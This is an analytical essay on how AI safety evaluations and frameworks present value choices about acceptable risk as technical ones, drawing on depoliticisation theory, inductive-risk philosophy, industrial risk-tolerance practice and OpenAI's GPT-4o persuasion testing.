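# When AI safety evaluations and assurance present political choices as technical ones

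## How a political choice can be presented as a technical one

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new model before release and publish the results. Government testing institutes and outside experts also run tests. Much of what these groups publish is measurement, such as how often a model completed a hacking exercise or refused to help with a toxin. But the same documents also contain decisions that no test result can settle: how much danger is tolerable, whose safety counts and who gets to decide. Political scientists, anthropologists and philosophers of science have studied for decades how such decisions come to look like engineering. Most of their work predates current AI systems but applies to them with some adjustment.

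### The documents and their readers

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Developers publish the results with the model in a report called a system card, which also gives the safety reasoning behind its release. A developer's safety framework is a standing policy on which test results require which safeguards, or a halt. Frameworks commonly use capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability, such as being able to walk a novice through making a pathogen, that trigger a consequence once a model reaches them. Capability thresholds describe the model, so they differ from risk thresholds, which are stated limits on the likelihood and severity of harm that someone will accept. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

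A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Engineers in older hazardous industries, such as nuclear power, wrote safety cases long before AI companies did. They use the broader term "assurance case" for the same form of argument about any property, such as security.

The executives who decide whether to release a model, with what safeguards, and to whom rely most on these documents. Officials read them to judge whether they can leave a company to regulate itself. Customers read them before they build on the model, and journalists and campaigners read them for grounds to object. Almost none of these outside readers can rerun the tests, so they take the measurements on trust, along with any judgments presented with them.

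*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) has a section headed "Evaluation is never value-neutral". It describes a typical evaluation in which a team picks a harm, turns it into something countable, measures it, and judges the result against a baseline such as "fair" or "safe enough". Picking the harm means deciding which harms matter. Making it countable means deciding where the harm is likely to show. For example, a team that measures social bias by the model's associations between gender and occupation has already taken a view on what bias is and where it does harm. The baseline depends on how the system is used, since a rate of factual error that is tolerable in a creative-writing tool may be intolerable in a news service.

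Where a team stops measuring is also a choice. Weidinger and colleagues note that a test of how often a model gets facts wrong cannot show whether anyone is misled, which depends on who uses the system and how, or whether public trust suffers, which depends on institutions far outside the laboratory. All of these researchers worked at Google DeepMind, so the claim that evaluations carry values has been published by a developer's own staff.

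Decisions like these are value choices, which evidence alone cannot settle because they depend on how someone weighs harms, benefits or interests. Technical framing means presenting a question as one for specialists to settle by measurement or engineering. This is often appropriate. For example, people who know about exploits should judge whether a model can write a working one for a given piece of software. The framing misleads only when the question also involves a value choice.

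### Depoliticisation

Political scientists use the term "depoliticisation" for the removal of a contested choice from open political argument, either by moving the decision elsewhere or by denying that there is a choice. Much of the early work on it concerned British economic policy. Burnham (2015), in *Depoliticisation*, describes state managers who place the contested character of governing "at one remove" and yet gain political control. Wamsley (2024), in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation*, explains that this appeals to ministers because authority over unpopular measures passes to a body that voters see less of and can less easily hold to account, and the government escapes the blame.

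Central banking is a clear example. In May 1997 Gordon Brown, then the British finance minister, let the Bank of England set interest rates, but the Treasury kept the power to set the inflation target. A committee of economists could then treat each month's rate decision largely as a forecasting problem. By setting the target, the Treasury had already settled much of the political question of how many jobs to risk for how much price stability.

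In *Depoliticisation*, Flinders and Buller (2006) sort the practice into three tactics. In institutional depoliticisation, politicians hand a subject to unelected administrators, who have wide discretion within a mandate that the politicians wrote. In rule-based depoliticisation, politicians bind themselves to an explicit rule and can then tell objectors that the rule leaves them no choice. In preference-shaping depoliticisation, a government tries to change what people believe is open to argument by declaring a matter beyond politics, so that anyone who proposes an alternative looks irrational.

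All three have plausible counterparts in AI. A testing institute or an internal safety board resembles the unelected administrator. A capability threshold in a safety framework is an explicit rule. The belief that science will eventually determine how safe is safe enough would be a form of preference-shaping if it spread.

Depoliticisation is not disreputable in itself. Flinders and Buller record that ministers, think tanks, the World Bank and the United Nations have all openly championed it as a way to make states more capable and more credible. The same argument applies fairly well to AI. A company that fixes a capability threshold a year ahead has committed itself before the launch date arrives and the sales department starts to apply pressure, and a rule that gave way to every argument would not protect anyone. The drawback is that people who encounter the rule later tend to forget that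 someone made a trade-off when writing it.

These theories are harder to apply to companies. *Rethinking Depoliticisation*, in Policy & Politics, argues that the best-known studies focus on ministers and other state actors and arguably ignore everyone else. An AI developer's decision to release a model has mostly never belonged to a parliament, so no minister could move it elsewhere. Colin Hay's *Why We Hate Politics* (2007) handles this case better. It maps how issues move between government, wider public debate, private decision and, at the far end, a realm of necessity, where people regard the outcome as fate. Issues can move in either direction. Smacking children, for example, was a private family matter until legislators took it up. On this map, a release decision starts as a private one, and the question is whether it moves toward necessity ("the results required it") or toward public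 argument.

Anthropologists of development have described how political questions come to be treated as technical ones. In *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990), James Ferguson studied a rural development project in Lesotho. Its planners described the country as a place of isolated farmers who lacked roads, markets and technique, although its men had worked in South African mines for generations. The project largely failed to improve agriculture, but it extended the state bureaucracy's reach into the mountains and turned poverty into a problem of farming methods. Ferguson did not think anyone had planned either result. In *The Will to Improve* (2007), a study of Indonesia, Tania Murray Li used the term "rendering technical" for the way experts describe a problem in terms of the remedies they can offer and leave out what they cannot remedy, typically who owns the land and who holds power. An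 AI laboratory may be tempted to do the same if it has an excellent test for dangerous instructions but no test for whether the people exposed to a risk would consent to it.

### The argument from inductive risk

These theories explain how a choice can become hidden, but they do not prove that any particular laboratory result involved one. A sceptic could reasonably object that such a result is simply a measurement and involves no choice. The argument from inductive risk responds to this objection.

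Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument its best-known form, and began by discarding the weaker arguments of his own side. A society must value science to have any, researchers prefer some problems to others, and they bring their prejudices to work. An opponent can grant all that and still insist that the reasoning itself stays clean. Rudner therefore went after the reasoning:

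1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so whoever accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious a mistake would be, and there are two mistakes to consider: accepting a false hypothesis and rejecting a true one.
4. How serious a mistake would be is an ethical question. Whoever accepts or rejects a hypothesis has therefore made a value judgement.

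Rudner took his examples from factory inspection. We want very high confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, but much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The statistics might be identical in the two cases, but a mistake by the inspector would have different consequences for people. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project physicists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic detonation would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, why they chose that value and not a higher one, and whether anyone had consciously framed the problem that way.

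The philosopher Carl Hempel later named the chance of such errors inductive risk. He held that a rule for accepting hypotheses has no clear meaning until someone has assigned a value to each possible outcome, right or wrong. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas argued that Hempel had considered this risk only at the final step, when researchers decide whether to accept a hypothesis. Researchers can also make errors when they choose a method, classify their observations and interpret them, and an error at any of these points can harm someone.

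Her main case is a two-year study of rats dosed with dioxin, an industrial pollutant, which Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. American regulators came to rely on it heavily. The key evidence was slides of liver tissue from female rats, about fifty animals at each dose. A pathologist re-read the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and a team of seven read them again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three readings of the same slides produced three different sets of tumour counts. The team of seven could not agree, so they voted, and described four votes out of seven as a consensus.

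A pathologist who judges every borderline lesion harmless will miss some cancers, making dioxin look safer than it is and exposing the public to harm. If the pathologist instead calls them all tumours, dioxin will look more dangerous than it is, and factories will pay for unnecessary controls. Douglas considers hiding each slide's dose from the pathologists as a remedy, but finds that this could not fully work because the high-dose livers, which included most of the borderline cases, had other damage that revealed their dose. A larger study would have reduced both kinds of error, but a two-year study with only 200 rats cost about $3 million. Each count therefore involved a trade-off between public health and industrial expense, and Maine weakened its water-quality standards based on the 1990 reading. A legislator who saw only the table of counts would have had no reason to suspect any of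 this. People who grade AI evaluations also face borderline cases, such as an exploit that partly works.

### Jeffrey's reply

The most influential objection to Rudner's argument came three years later, in Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). Jeffrey argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. They should instead report how probable each one is and leave the value judgements to whoever has to act.

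He gives the example of a batch of polio vaccine from which inspectors have tested a sample and found it clean. A doctor wants to know whether the batch is free of live virus because of a child, and a veterinarian because of a pet monkey. A level of confidence that is enough for the monkey may not be enough for the child, so the scientist can't serve both with a single verdict. Adopting the strictest standard would give the veterinarian the wrong answer. But if the scientist gives them both the same probability, each can weigh it against their own stakes. Thoughtful defenders of technical framing have something like this in mind for AI, with testers reporting and someone with the authority to do so deciding.

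Rudner had anticipated this move. He wrote that anyone who states that the probability is *p* accepts the hypothesis that it is *p*, which raises the same problem again. Jeffrey replied that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other, though he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. He also admitted that his picture looks nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation.

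Douglas gave two further arguments for this point in a later chapter, *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. First, an estimate of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so somebody must judge whether it is reliable enough to pass on. This moves the value judgement back a level, where fewer people will notice it. Second, researchers make many choices early on and cannot always carry the resulting uncertainty through to the final figure. For example, epidemiologists often learn causes of death from death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers. Nobody knows the error rate, so epidemiologists cannot honestly include it in their calculations.

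MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, defends Jeffrey against this criticism. He argues that uncertainty about a probability can be included in the probability itself, and that assessors can tell decision-makers how much confidence an estimate deserves, as the UN climate panel already does. Where an early choice is doubtful, they can run several models, show how much the answer changes, and use the whole range in a formal analysis that makes the values explicit. He also objects to leaving value judgments to experts, asking what entitles a toxicologist to decide how much public health is worth how much industrial cost. He adds that regulators often settle such matters in advance, by convention or by law, so individual analysts have less discretion than the philosophers suppose. He grants that this only moves the responsibility up to the institution that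 wrote the rules.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) go further in a more recent attack, *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* They deny that scientists need social values to keep their standards of evidence from being arbitrary, and they warn that bringing in such values would invite wishful thinking and make rational agreement harder. They also distinguish whether evidence is sufficient for science from whether it is sufficient for action.

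The dispute over whether values enter into science itself remains open, but it matters less for AI releases because a release is an action. MacGillivray calls it ludicrous to suppose that risk analysis as a whole could be free of values, and he lists the choice of decision criteria among the parts that depend on them. So the two camps disagree about whether values enter during testing, but agree that they enter by the time somebody acts. Even a strict follower of Jeffrey, who would have the scientist report only the probability, should object when a developer reports a probability in a system card and then, in the same tone and without stating any stakes, declares the risk acceptable.

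### An invented release decision

An invented example shows how much that last sentence can matter, though no developer is known to decide this way. Let *p* be the probability, given all the test results, that a model is dangerous. Let *D* be the harm from delaying a safe model, and *H* the harm from releasing a dangerous one. This simple version assumes that releasing a safe model and holding back a dangerous one do no harm.

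Jeffrey's rule for rational choice is to multiply each outcome's value by its probability, add up, and take the action that comes out better. Release has an expected cost of *pH*. Delay has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. Release is therefore justified only when

*pH* < (1 − *p*)*D*, which rearranges to *p* < *D* / (*D* + *H*).

Only the ratio of *H* to *D* matters, so anyone using the formula has to say how many times worse a catastrophe would be than a needless delay, but doesn't have to express either in dollars. Suppose the testers report *p* = 5%, and two boards of directors read the same report.

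| How the board weighs the errors | Limit on *p* | Expected cost of release | Expected cost of delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *H* is 99 times *D* | 1% | 4.95*D* | 0.95*D* | Hold back |
| *H* is 4 times *D* | 20% | 0.20*D* | 0.95*D* | Release |

Both boards have the same evidence, and neither has made a mistake. When *p* is 5%, the decision depends on whether *H* is more or less than 19 times *D*, which further tests of the model's abilities won't show. More testing could change *p*, however. Both boards would release the model if *p* fell to 0.5%, and neither would if it rose to 40%. Evidence settles some cases whatever one's values, and a purely technical presentation of those cases leaves out little that would change the outcome.

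Real decisions involve more hidden choices than this one. *H* and *D* fall on different people: a delay harms the company and the users who would have benefited, while a disaster may harm people who never used the product. Putting both on a single scale means weighing one group's interests against another's. The rule of multiplying and adding is also optional. Jeffrey discusses an alternative from the statistician Abraham Wald, which is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. If this rule is applied directly to the two boards, *p* no longer matters. The worst result of release is *H* and the worst result of delay is *D*, so the model stays in the laboratory as long as *H* is larger. Jeffrey thought this rule too cautious as a general policy. He accepted that a person would sometimes do well to follow it, but conceded that he had no account of when.

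The rat liver example applies here too. Suppose some test runs were ambiguous and the testers reached 5% by counting them as dangerous. If they had counted them as harmless, the figure would have been 0.8%, and even the board with the 1% limit would have released the model. If that board published its full reasoning, outsiders would still not see that the decision depended on how the testers counted the ambiguous runs.

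### Three questions to put to a document

From all this one can draw three questions to ask of any system card, safety framework or safety case.

1. Does the document contain a value choice?
2. Do its authors say so?
3. Can anyone outside the deciding body challenge that choice with effect?

The question of whether a value choice is present comes from the argument from inductive risk. The question of whether that choice is disclosed matters to people who otherwise disagree. Rudner thought objectivity consisted at least partly in being precise about which value judgements an inquiry involves, and that making them unconsciously leaves part of scientific method "scientifically out of control". MacGillivray wants values kept out of the assessment so that they are clearly visible in the decision. Weidinger and colleagues call for evaluators to identify and document their normative choices as a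 first step toward accountability.

The literature on depoliticisation is concerned with contestability, the ability of people outside the deciding body to challenge a choice, receive an answer and possibly change the outcome. Disclosure does not guarantee this, since a board could print "*H* is 4 times *D*" on the first page of its system card and ignore every letter it received. Weidinger and colleagues hold that thresholds for "safe enough" are legitimate only if they come from adequate institutions or processes, and they name expert groups, democratic bodies and fair deliberation that centres the people affected. That list leaves plenty of room for disagreement, because an expert group and a parliament give outsiders very different opportunities to challenge a decision.

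Every evaluation contains value choices, so a yes to the question about them is not evidence of concealment. How the evaluators handled those choices is more informative. Any answer to the three questions is also compatible with good faith. Rudner specified that he was analysing the logic of accepting a hypothesis, and he left what goes on in scientists' heads to sociologists and psychologists. Douglas explains scientists' silence about value choices innocently, by pointing out that the methods, data and results sections of a paper report what was done and rarely mention the alternatives. Douglas adds that most scientists believe values have no legitimate place in their work, so they avoid discussing choices that involved values. An engineer who writes that a model "does not reach the threshold" may be sincerely following the same convention.

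Sincerity makes the framing harder to detect, because there may be no record of anyone deciding to hide anything. Analysts can look for it in four ways. They can hold the evidence fixed and vary the values, as with the two boards, to see whether the conclusion changes. They can trace a claim back to its evidence and look for a step that no test supports. They can compare successive versions of a document to see whether a commitment changed while the evidence stayed the same. Or they can analyse frames, the words and categories authors use to assign some questions to specialists and leave others unasked.

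## Who sets the level of acceptable risk

Each board in the invented release decision needed a limit on risk before it could use the test results to decide. Weapons programmes, chemical plants and nuclear power stations need limits too, and governments have had decades to work out who should set them. Their practice varies a good deal, and parts of it are less democratic than critics of AI developers suggest. These critics usually judge the developers against the older industries.

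### The Pentagon's matrix

American weapons programmes follow a standard called MIL-STD-882. Its 2012 edition, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety*, treats risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and probability. An engineer who finds a hazard gives it a severity category and a probability level, then reads the risk level from a matrix.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
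|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A mishap is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put three people in hospital, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. The probability levels are mostly defined in words, though "improbable" generally means less than one in a million. A fuel leak is a serious risk if it could kill a mechanic and is unlikely but possible during an aircraft's life. If a redesign makes the leak improbable, the risk drops to medium.

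The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation", so a medium rating in the matrix does not determine whether anyone should live with the risk. A separate Pentagon instruction names the authority. When this edition appeared, the instruction reserved decisions to accept high risks for the top acquisition executive of the military department concerned, and decisions to accept serious risks for the program executive officer below. The manager of the individual programme could accept medium and low risks. A representative of the system's users, equal in rank to the person accepting the risk, must formally agree to any serious or high risk.

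This arrangement makes clear who is responsible and keeps the decision away from the contractor who built the system. But the categories contain value choices that the standard does not justify. One death, a thousand deaths and the loss of a $10 million machine all fall into the same category. The 2012 revision raised the dollar figures, so an equipment loss now has to be larger to rank with a death. Members of the public take no part in accepting a risk. According to DeLuca, a 2023 change added material on reducing harm to civilians, and a working group was to recommend whether to revise the standard, cancel it or replace parts of it with non-government standards.

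### Tolerable risk in Britain

Britain's process was more public. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 after publishing the comments it had received and after a second inquiry had examined the document.

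According to the revised version, people had tended to treat the extent of industrial risk as a matter for experts. Many experts thought the numbers too uncertain and too difficult for ordinary people, and some said openly that public discussion only stirred up objections. HSE disagreed, holding that final judgements about tolerability "are not matters for experts alone" and belong to the people who bear the risk. It also deliberately wrote of "tolerating" risk, which means living with it for some benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible, whereas "accepting" a risk means taking it more or less as it stands.

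HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets out the approach for industry in general. It classes risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. The upper limit of tolerable risk is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", and 1 in 1,000 for workers. For both groups, risks below 1 in a million a year are broadly acceptable.

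The commonly quoted figures are therefore correct, but they are easy to misread. If all 70 million people in a country faced an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000, about 7,000 would die each year. At 1 in a million, about 70 would. Only people who live near a power station face a risk from it close to the upper limit of 1 in 10,000. If 5,000 people lived exactly at that limit, one would die every two years on average. The risk from an AI model that anyone can use isn't confined to people nearby, so applying a power station's limit to it could permit far more deaths.

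Individual risk also doesn't show whether people die separately or together. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an event that killed the entire population would put each person exactly at the public limit. Hardly anyone would regard that as equivalent to 7,000 separate fatal accidents a year, although the expected number of deaths is the same. HSE therefore also proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

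HSE based that number on the risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed that risk, and ministers judged it to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns against applying the number to very different hazards, such as a burst dam. It also concedes that there is no agreed way to weigh the death of a child against that of an elderly person, or to weigh irreversible harm to future generations.

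The limits matter less in practice than their fame suggests. HSE remarks that they "rarely bite", since most British industries do much better than the limits require and public concern often decides the matter first. In the late 1990s, the average risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, within the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords were endangering tenants to avoid paying for simple safety checks.

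Operators make most day-to-day decisions about risk under the duty to keep it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2,000 people near a plant each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of death a year. Over 25 years, that is 0.5 expected deaths. A new valve that halved the risk would prevent 0.25 expected deaths, a benefit worth £500,000 if preventing one death is valued at £2 million. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the valve if it cost £800,000. ALARP would probably require it at that price, but not at £50 million.

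Someone has to decide where between those prices a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* describes inspectors making this judgement case by case when they assess safety cases. The principle is explicitly biased toward safety, but officials therefore decide how large that bias is. Critics have called the principle vague, and some say it encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation.

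### The charge that developers took over the decision

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers have taken a decision that belongs to the public. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. Their argument has five steps:

1. Democratic societies settled how much risk to tolerate from technologies such as nuclear power.
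2. Nobody has done the same for AI.
3. Developers and AI safety organisations have filled the gap with tolerances of their own, citing a race with China and speculative existential risks.
4. They have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering while changing what it means, which the paper calls "safety revisionism".
5. The standards that result are lower than those they replaced.

Their main subject is military AI, though they expect lax military standards to spread to policing, energy and other civilian uses.

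The historical step of the argument relies on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found formal risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy technologists' role ends once they have quantified the risks, and he saw it as a sign of autocracy when technocrats went on to decide which risks were acceptable. The British record, with its inquiries, published comments and ministers answerable to Parliament, fits this view quite well. Khlaaf and Myers West cite MIL-STD-882 as a standard that defines thresholds for acceptable risk, but it fits Starr's view badly because a government official accepts the risk and the public has no say.

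Starr supplied numbers for others to judge, but he also recommended limits himself. Khlaaf and Myers West report that he proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per person per year, and a design target of 1 in 100 million. (They give the target as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but 1 in 100 million is 0.01 per million.) An engineer can recommend a limit without usurping anyone's authority, provided that someone else decides whether to adopt it.

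Regulators have also deliberated less for themselves than the argument implies. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found three main ways of choosing a level: inferring it from risks that people already run, copying other industries, and cost-benefit analysis. Most regulators appear to have copied other industries. Even so, the yearly probability they accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

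Inferring tolerance from behaviour has a weakness, because people may put up with a risk they have never endorsed. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say what level of risk would be acceptable. The respondents generally considered the existing levels too high. The sample was small and hardly representative, but the result is a reason to ask people directly before assuming they consent to the risks they live with.

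Khlaaf and Myers West's claim about the gap is well supported. Koessler and colleagues, who are far more sympathetic to the developers' general approach, also found that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. It is less clear that developers "seize" the decision, as Khlaaf and Myers West put it. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define those thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or other factors. The host governments welcomed companies into this role, which is closer to the delegation Flinders and Buller described than to a seizure.

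Rivalry between states can be a legitimate reason to run a larger risk, since HSE observes that what is tolerable "may differ in peace or war". But Khlaaf and Myers West can fairly object to a company invoking that reason on the public's behalf while selling the product. They cite articles in which industry figures and their allies urge faster adoption to stay ahead of China, which are good evidence of lobbying. Showing that the race with China changed a particular threshold would require comparing versions of a framework and finding a change that new evidence did not explain.

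Their best evidence is a phrase in Google DeepMind's framework, which spoke of a robustness target "based on a safety case". In established practice, a decision about tolerable risk first sets the target, and the safety case then has to show that the system meets it. A developer that derives the target from its own safety case has decided for itself what standard its system must meet.

They contrast this with safety integrity levels, which engineers use to specify how reliable a protective system must be. Suppose a reactor vessel would burst once in 10 years without protection, and the tolerable rate is once in 50,000 years. The protective system must then cut the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it can fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed. That requirement falls in level 3 of 4. A developer's claim that its model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" includes no such figure.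 The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the calculation also needs a reliable estimate of how often the vessel would burst without protection. A democratic decision could set a tolerable rate for AI, but it could not provide the equivalent estimate.

Khlaaf and Myers West establish that outsiders cannot tell how much risk a developer has accepted, which alone would be a serious failing in a chemical plant. But their conclusion that thresholds have fallen goes beyond the evidence, because a framework that states no probability cannot be compared with a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

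### Why developers set limits on capabilities

The numbers are missing for a defensible reason. Koessler and colleagues, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, consider risk thresholds better founded in principle than capability thresholds, because they refer directly to harm. A risk threshold might, for example, forbid a model from raising the probability of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. Capability thresholds are less direct, because the same capability may be harmless or disastrous, depending on how many people want to misuse it and how well society has prepared.

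Even so, they recommend that companies mainly use capability thresholds for now, because testers can measure capabilities much more reliably than anyone can estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe. There are too few past incidents to calculate a rate, so assessors rely on modelling and expert judgement, and may miss a route to harm altogether. Scientists also have a poor understanding of how the systems work and why they fail. The relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might misuse them.

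Under their proposal, the company therefore states a risk threshold, uses it to help choose capability thresholds, and then bases its decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. To illustrate the second step, suppose the limit is a 1 in 1,000 yearly increase in the chance of a biological attack, and a model that can troubleshoot laboratory work would raise each hostile group's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. If 20 groups try each year, the added risk is about 1 in 500, which is over the limit, but if only 5 try, it is about 1 in 2,000, which is under. Tests of the model would give the same result in both cases, and the company probably does not know how many groups there are.

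If risk estimates are too unreliable to decide a release, they are also an unreliable basis for choosing the capability that decides it. The proposal moves the uncertainty to an earlier stage that readers of a system card never see, much as Douglas said of value judgements in science. Koessler and colleagues partly answer this objection by insisting that risk thresholds should only inform the choice, alongside expert judgement and principles of safe design. They value a limit fixed in advance because it restrains a company, but acknowledge that the company may then be tempted to produce a conveniently low risk estimate.

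Koessler and colleagues do not treat the level of acceptable risk as a technical matter. Setting it means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and whether to worry more about missing a danger or raising a false alarm. Defining the risk also involves such choices. A limit on harm within 12 months would suit the business calendar, but it would leave out a biological weapon that took several years to build. They call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds, and encourage companies to experiment in the meantime.

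### Criteria that companies write for themselves

The European Union has taken a middle course. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Code, developers of the most capable models commit to stating in advance how they will decide whether each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, is acceptable. They must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, can add estimates of risk, and must justify their choices. They also commit to proceeding only if they judge the risks acceptable.

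The Code requires companies to have criteria for acceptable risk but lets them write their own, and it sets no numerical limit equivalent to HSE's 1 in 10,000. The Commission's AI Office receives the company's framework and can question it. HSE also expects operators to make their own case for safety, but against limits it has published.

Companies have been left to choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, and those criteria are hard to compare. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature and found that developers most often use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk. These thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often leave out the circumstances that make it likely. They are particularly unsuited to risks to fundamental rights, because a test of the model's performance may not reveal them.

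Many developers also judge marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline, but they disagree about the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues list comparisons with human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. The choice can decide whether a model passes. Suppose each new model is 5% riskier than the one before, and the company considers a 5% increase too small to matter. After ten models the risk is 63% higher, although every release passed. A company that compared each model with the world before the first one would have noticed the total increase. Comparing with competitors' models creates a different problem, because each company can excuse a reckless release on the grounds that others are reckless too.

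Judging a new system against a baseline can be reasonable. European transport regulators have long required new systems to be at least as safe as existing ones, and a model that offers nothing beyond what a library does will do little harm. But an AI developer can choose its own baseline, whereas transport regulators hold everyone to a shared principle. Ziosi and colleagues leave open how to define acceptance criteria that connect to actual harm, and say that affected members of the public should be among those who work on it.

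### Value choices, disclosure and challenge

All of these arrangements contain value choices, including the Pentagon's matrix, which looks the most like pure engineering. They differ more in how much they disclose about those choices. HSE writes that the boundaries between its regions reflect "the value preferences of stakeholders" as well as what is practicable. The Pentagon's standard states that acceptance depends on what an official is willing to accept, but doesn't explain why a death should rank with a $10 million loss. A developer's framework typically gives the capability thresholds but not how many deaths, at what probability, the company is prepared to risk below them. Koessler and colleagues observe that the ethical view behind such criteria is rarely explicit in other industries either.

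The opportunity to challenge the accepted level of risk varies most of all. Objectors to British nuclear power could dispute the tolerability limits at a public inquiry, and HSE revised its document afterwards. Neighbours of a plant have far less influence over an inspector's judgement of what is grossly disproportionate. Under MIL-STD-882, the users' representative can withhold agreement to a serious risk, which protects soldiers better than civilians. For most AI releases, outsiders who think the risk is too high can write to the company or complain to the press, and the company decides whether to answer. The EU's AI Office has more leverage, but it would be questioning a limit that the company chose.

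## OpenAI's risk labels and the persuasion category

OpenAI wrote its own criteria for the risk of AI persuasion in 2023, used them to label a released model in 2024, and withdrew them in 2025, when it removed persuasion from its safety framework. It published a document at each step, so outsiders can follow the whole process.

### The 2023 scale

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in every category, before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop one further only if that score was high or below.

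| Persuasion level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact |
| Medium | Persuade about as well as typical human content, such as a reputable op-ed or a talk with a randomly assigned person | Similar to hiring a large, very cheap, moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Persuade as well as a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
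| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Could help someone control nation-states or extract secrets |

OpenAI compared models with human persuaders because it was worried that a model could produce any persuasive content up to its own level at almost no cost, whereas strong persuasion usually takes people a lot of effort. OpenAI called its estimates of the levels "speculative" and expected to refine them. It did not define "country-wide change agent", although that phrase marked the line between a model it could release and one it could not.

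### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o

GPT-4o handles text, images and speech. OpenAI had already released the text version when it published the *GPT‑4o System Card* in August 2024. For the persuasion test, the company registered its thresholds in advance, which stops researchers from changing them after seeing the results. It then studied text and voice separately.

In the text study, OpenAI measured how GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations affected people's opinions on political topics, including abortion, the minimum wage and immigration, and compared them with articles by professional human writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the professionals overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve instances. OpenAI does not list the twelve, but its chart covers three topics, splits the results into liberal and conservative, and includes two AI formats, which would make twelve comparisons.

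The voice study surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where three election forecasters considered the Senate race safe, presumably to avoid swaying a close contest. Participants listened to an audio clip or held a conversation, with either GPT-4o or a human as the speaker. OpenAI measured the effect on their hypothetical party preference, and again a week later. After the second survey, it played participants clips arguing the opposite side to limit any lasting influence.

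| Voice intervention | Effect immediately | Effect after one week |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o conversation | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Human conversation | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| GPT-4o audio clip | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Human audio clip | 7.82% | 1.19% |

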